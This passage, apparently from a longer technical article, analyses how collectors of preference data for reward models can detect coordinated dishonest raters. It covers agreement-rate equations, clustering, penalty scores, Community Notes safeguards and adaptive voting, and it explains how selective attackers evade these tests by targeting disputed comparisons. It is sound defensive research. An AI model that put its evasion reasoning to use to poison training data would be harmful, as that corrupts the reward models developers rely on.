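The collector can measure the left side from the votes, but the equations have too many unknowns to solve without further assumptions. Kleindessner and Awasthi assume that at least n/2 + 2 of the n raters are honest, meaning that each one's error rate is below one half and constant across items. They don't need to know which raters are honest. In a pool of 227, at least 116 must be honest, so up to 111 could be attackers. With unlimited overlap, the equations then have only one solution that meets the assumption. If exactly half the raters are honest, two solutions can fit, each with a different half of the raters as the reliable ones.

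The method is consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the true error rates as the overlap grows, but the guarantee improves slowly. The possible error in a rater's estimate shrinks with the fourth root of the error in the measured agreement rates, so halving the possible error can take 256 times as many shared items. For a pool of 227 raters, the method's formula requires about 730 shared items per pair to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every measured agreement rate is within 10 percentage points of the truth.

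Varying item difficulty breaks the assumption. Kleindessner and Awasthi mention that a weaker condition is enough: each honest rater's error rate must have zero covariance with everyone else's. But if some items are hard for everybody, honest raters make more mistakes on the same items, so their errors have positive covariance.

Suppose, for example, that 80 items are easy and 20 are disputed. All honest raters have an ability of 2. A minority of raters are attackers, who make mistakes on easy items as often as honest raters do but get every disputed item wrong.

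| Pair | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| Two honest raters | 87.3% |
| An honest rater and an attacker | 86.2% |
| Two attackers | 97.2% |

The honest raters' true error rate is 10.4%, which would produce only 81.3% agreement if their errors were unrelated. To fit the higher figure, the equations underestimate that rate at 6.8%. They also put the attackers' error rate at 8.1%, when it is really 21.4%. The attackers therefore look only slightly worse than everyone else, much as they do under GLAD.

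However, the same calculation reveals the coordination. With error rates of 8.1%, two attackers should agree on 85% of items if their errors were independent, but they agree on 97%. This fits the equations only if the covariance between them is large. Kleindessner and Awasthi suggest ignoring raters with large covariances when inferring the labels, which would remove these attackers despite their low error rates. It would not remove a lone attacker, whose errors match no other rater's.

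The example is simpler than real data because all honest raters have the same ability. If their abilities differ, there may be no set of constant error rates that fits all the pairs exactly, and some honest pairs could show covariance too.

### Separating honest and dishonest groups

Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, use the whole table of agreement rates. They show that if honest raters follow the Dawid–Skene model, K² underlying patterns are enough to explain how often they agree, where K is the number of possible answers. For a comparison between two responses, that is four patterns. Colluding attackers can agree with each other in ways these patterns don't explain. The method estimates the patterns and divides the raters into two groups.

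This doesn't reveal which group is honest. The collector must either assume the larger group is honest or know one trusted rater and treat that rater's group as honest. With a trusted rater, the method can in principle handle a dishonest majority if there are more than K² honest raters and they differ enough from each other.

Difficulty is less of a problem for this approach than for the equations of Kleindessner and Awasthi. If items come in two levels of difficulty, the same algebra gives eight patterns instead of four. The honest raters still form a recognizable group, but the collector needs more honest raters and must allow for the extra patterns. Traganitis and Giannakis did not test this.

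They tested attackers who imitate honest raters on most items, using a simulation with 60 raters and 5,000 items in which each pair of raters shared about 200 items. When 30% of the raters were attackers who gave the same wrong answer to many of the items, the method identified them accurately. When those attackers corrupted only a small share of the items, the method put everyone in one group and detected no attack. The simulation picked the corrupted items at random, whereas a selective attacker would corrupt only disputed ones.

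On some real datasets with simulated attackers, labels also became less accurate when only a tenth of the raters were attackers, but improved when there were more. Traganitis and Giannakis suggest that their clustering step struggles when one group is much smaller than the other. This imbalance is likely in preference collection.

### When attackers are indistinguishable

No test that uses only the votes can catch every group of raters who act together. Jagabathula and colleagues prove this even for items that honest raters always get right. In the simplest case, there is one honest rater and one attacker, who gives the opposite answer on every item. Swapping their names would leave the data looking the same, so nobody can tell from the votes which rater is honest.

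With k attackers, the same symmetry can make them indistinguishable from k honest raters. The theorem covers every rule that works from the votes alone, without outside information about raters or items. It also gives a minimum number of items that such attackers can make any rule get wrong in the worst case:

½ × (the size of the largest set of items judged by at most k honest raters in total).

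The half appears because a rule that can't tell the two groups apart can still guess.

This minimum depends on how the collector assigns the work. If only the same three honest raters judge a batch of 20 items, three attackers who reach that batch can make at least ten labels wrong. If the collector assigns items at random, with five honest votes on each, the minimum number of wrong labels that 30 attackers can guarantee may be as low as three to five in the whole dataset. Batches give some pairs of raters the overlap that an agreement test needs, but they also make many items depend on the same few honest raters. Giving every rater a common set of items avoids this problem.

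The theorem describes attackers who know all the honest votes and can choose which items to judge. Raters who are assigned comparisons and can't see other votes are much weaker, so the theorem shows what we can't rule out from the votes, but not what a typical group of raters could do.

### The hard-penalty score

Jagabathula and colleagues designed the hard-penalty score to limit the damage from such groups. The soft-penalty score divides each penalty among the raters who gave the same answer, so a large group of attackers can make its members look better than honest raters. The hard-penalty score instead gives one full penalty to a single rater on each side of every disagreement. It spreads these penalties as evenly as possible across raters, and each rater's score is the total of the penalties they receive.

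Suppose the same three attackers contradict three honest raters on each of 30 easy items, with different honest raters for each item, 90 in all. The honest side's 30 penalties can go to 30 different people, but the attackers' 30 have to go to the same three people, who get ten each. Under the soft-penalty score, each rater would get a penalty of one third for each item they judged.

The score can also choose labels. Where raters disagree, this rule compares the two people who received the penalties and accepts the answer of the one with fewer in total. If honest raters never make mistakes, the number of labels that k attackers can change is at most

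d₁ + d₂ + … + d₂ₖ.

Here d₁ is the most penalties any honest rater would get if one penalty per item were spread as evenly as possible among the honest raters, and d₂ is the next largest number. With 3,000 items spread evenly over 300 honest raters, each d is 10, so five attackers can change at most 100 labels. Another part of the theorem shows that they can always change at least 20.

This protection nearly disappears on disputed items. The bound adds a term to the sum for each honest rater who makes mistakes. Almost everyone makes mistakes on disputed items, so the sum covers nearly all the honest raters, and the bound does not rule out attackers changing nearly every label.

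The hard-penalty score also stops separating honest raters from attackers. In the earlier example with ten raters, nine honest people split five to four on each disputed item and the attacker joined the smaller side. Several honest raters on that side could take the penalty instead, so spreading penalties evenly gives each of the ten raters about six or seven. The score is useful against groups that overturn clear answers, but not against groups that only change close ones.

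### Where the difficulty estimates come from

To keep attackers from making easy items look hard, a collector can estimate difficulty without their votes. One option is to have a few trusted raters judge the items. Another is to predict difficulty from the text.

In the earlier example of a 5–3 vote, GLAD without a prior did not penalize the three dissenters. If trusted raters have already shown that β is 2, each dissenting vote pulls the dissenter's ability down by 1.96, about as much as any other known mistake on an easy item.

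This safeguard gives the collector a list of disputed items that the attackers can't influence, which the agreement and direction tests need. It doesn't remove the discount on items that really are disputed, because trusted raters would disagree on those too and β would correctly be low.

### Who chooses the work

Random assignment prevents attackers from concentrating on the comparisons where their votes matter most. If a fifth of all votes are on disputed comparisons, attackers who cast a tenth of all votes could cast half of the disputed votes by choosing only those comparisons. With random assignment, they would cast about a tenth of the disputed votes.

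Random assignment also makes it rare for attackers to rate the same comparison. Suppose three attackers belong to a pool of 1,000 raters, and the collector sends each of 40,000 comparisons to five raters at random. Two or more of the attackers would share only two or three comparisons, and all three would almost certainly never share one, so they could rarely combine to make an item look difficult. But the collector would also have almost no shared items for comparing them, which is another reason to add a common set.

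Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, lets contributors choose which notes to rate. The notes add context to posts, and the system displays a note if contributors who usually disagree find it helpful. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found in simulations that if 5–20% of raters were bad, they could suppress helpful notes that they targeted.

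Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe a safeguard that X has since added. The system calculates a second score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and it doesn't display a note as helpful if the two scores differ too much. Contributors can still rate any note, but a group can't get a note displayed as helpful with unsolicited ratings alone. They estimate that attackers would need 100 times as many accounts if only a random 1% of accounts could rate each note. This figure comes from a cost model, not from attacks on the live system. Several of the paper's authors work on Community Notes.

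X also looks for accounts whose ratings match unusually often. According to Selvam and colleagues, this pattern becomes easier to detect as the same accounts work together on more notes. The system can discard those ratings, or recalculate the scores without them and check which notes change most. A developer could similarly refit a reward model without a suspected group's votes. If the weight on length fell sharply, the developer would have reason to examine those votes more closely, even if the evidence of coordination were weak.

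### Extra votes on disputed items

Collecting more votes where raters disagree is a natural response to ambiguity. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, study a method that accepts clear answers early and sends the remaining items to more raters. If a perfectly careful rater would choose A with probability q, the number of votes needed to find the majority answer is proportional to

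1 / (2q − 1)².

An item with q = 0.55 therefore needs 64 times as many votes as one with q = 0.9, and no number of votes can settle an exact toss-up. In one simulation, the method needed about 180 votes per item to reach an error rate of 0.2%, compared with 360 when every item got the same number. Both figures are too high for preference collectors. The simulation also included no attackers, and its raters were either perfectly careful or guessing.

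Extra votes reduce one attacker's influence on an item, but if attackers make up a tenth of the pool, they also cast about a tenth of the extra votes. In the length example, a majority vote of three raters gave length a weight of 0.30. A majority vote of seven from the same pool gives 0.44, because a 55% share of the votes wins more often when more votes are counted. If the four additional votes come from trusted raters instead, the weight falls to 0.19.

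Extra votes from ordinary raters can strengthen a directional attack when the collector trains on majority labels. When the collector uses the raw share of votes as a soft label, the extra votes leave the average bias unchanged. Their main benefit is more overlap between raters, since an item with seven votes is shared by 21 pairs of raters and an item with three votes by only three pairs. Khetan and Oh assign raters at random in each round, which also matters here because an open queue would let attackers choose which disputed items to rate.

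### Separate reliability for easy and hard items

Under GLAD, a good record on easy items increases the weight of a rater's votes on disputed ones. If three honest raters with an ability of 1 choose A and two attackers with an estimated ability of 2 choose B, B wins by a total ability of 4 to 3. Without the extra weight from easy items, A would win by three votes to two.

Models can allow for attacks confined to ambiguous comparisons by letting a rater's error rate depend on both the rater and the item. *The Importance of Being Earnest in Crowdsourcing Systems* (2014) does this, and assumes that a collector can learn the average rates for different classes of rater from earlier work. A simpler version would give each rater one reliability for easy items and another for disputed ones, using a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the rater's own votes.

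The second number is very hard to estimate without known answers. Two honest raters who are each 55% accurate on disputed items agree on 50.5% of them, compared with 50% for two people who guess. A single pair would both have to rate about 90,000 disputed items for that difference to reach three standard deviations. Pooling many pairs would help, but few collections are large enough to give a useful estimate for each person.

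A collector can instead weight all raters equally on disputed items unless expert-checked answers justify doing otherwise. Attackers then can't use their reputation to gain extra weight on these items, and the collector loses little accuracy from honest raters, since even very able raters do only slightly better than others on near toss-ups. Specialists are an exception. On the number theory question, the collector would want to give more weight to someone who knows number theory, but would need evidence from that subject to do so.

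### One vote per comparison

None of the tests based on comparing votes works if each comparison has only one rater, which is the usual arrangement. Let P be the probability that the rater is right, σ(αβ) under GLAD. If A and B are equally likely to be right before anyone votes, then

P(vote for A) = ½ × P + ½ × (1 − P) = ½.

The first term covers cases where A is right and the rater says so, and the second covers cases where B is right and the rater is wrong. They add up to one half for any α and β. A set of 40,000 comparisons with one vote each therefore has the same probability, (½)⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰, whether every rater is perfect, guessing or dishonest. The votes can't move any rater's estimated ability away from the prior. The penalty scores also fail, because there are no disagreements to penalize.

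Two votes per item provide some information, since the chance of agreement depends on both raters' accuracies. But it depends only on a product:

P(agree) = ½ + ½ × (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies. An excellent rater paired with a weak one can agree just as often as two moderately good raters. A third rater resolves this, which is how the counts for Ruth, Sam and Tove could reveal three separate accuracies. All three pairs have to overlap, though not necessarily on the same items.

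When each item has only one vote, a collector can still use gold items, have experts check a sample, or test whether a rater favours long responses. None of these methods needs another rater's vote on the same item. A model that reads the content can also help. Cleanlab's *Improve Consensus Labels for Multiannotator Data* describes software that combines votes with a trained classifier's predictions and accepts data in which some items have only one label. For preferences, a reward model can replace the classifier, but like other methods of correcting flipped labels, it gives little basis for rejecting a dishonest vote on a close comparison.
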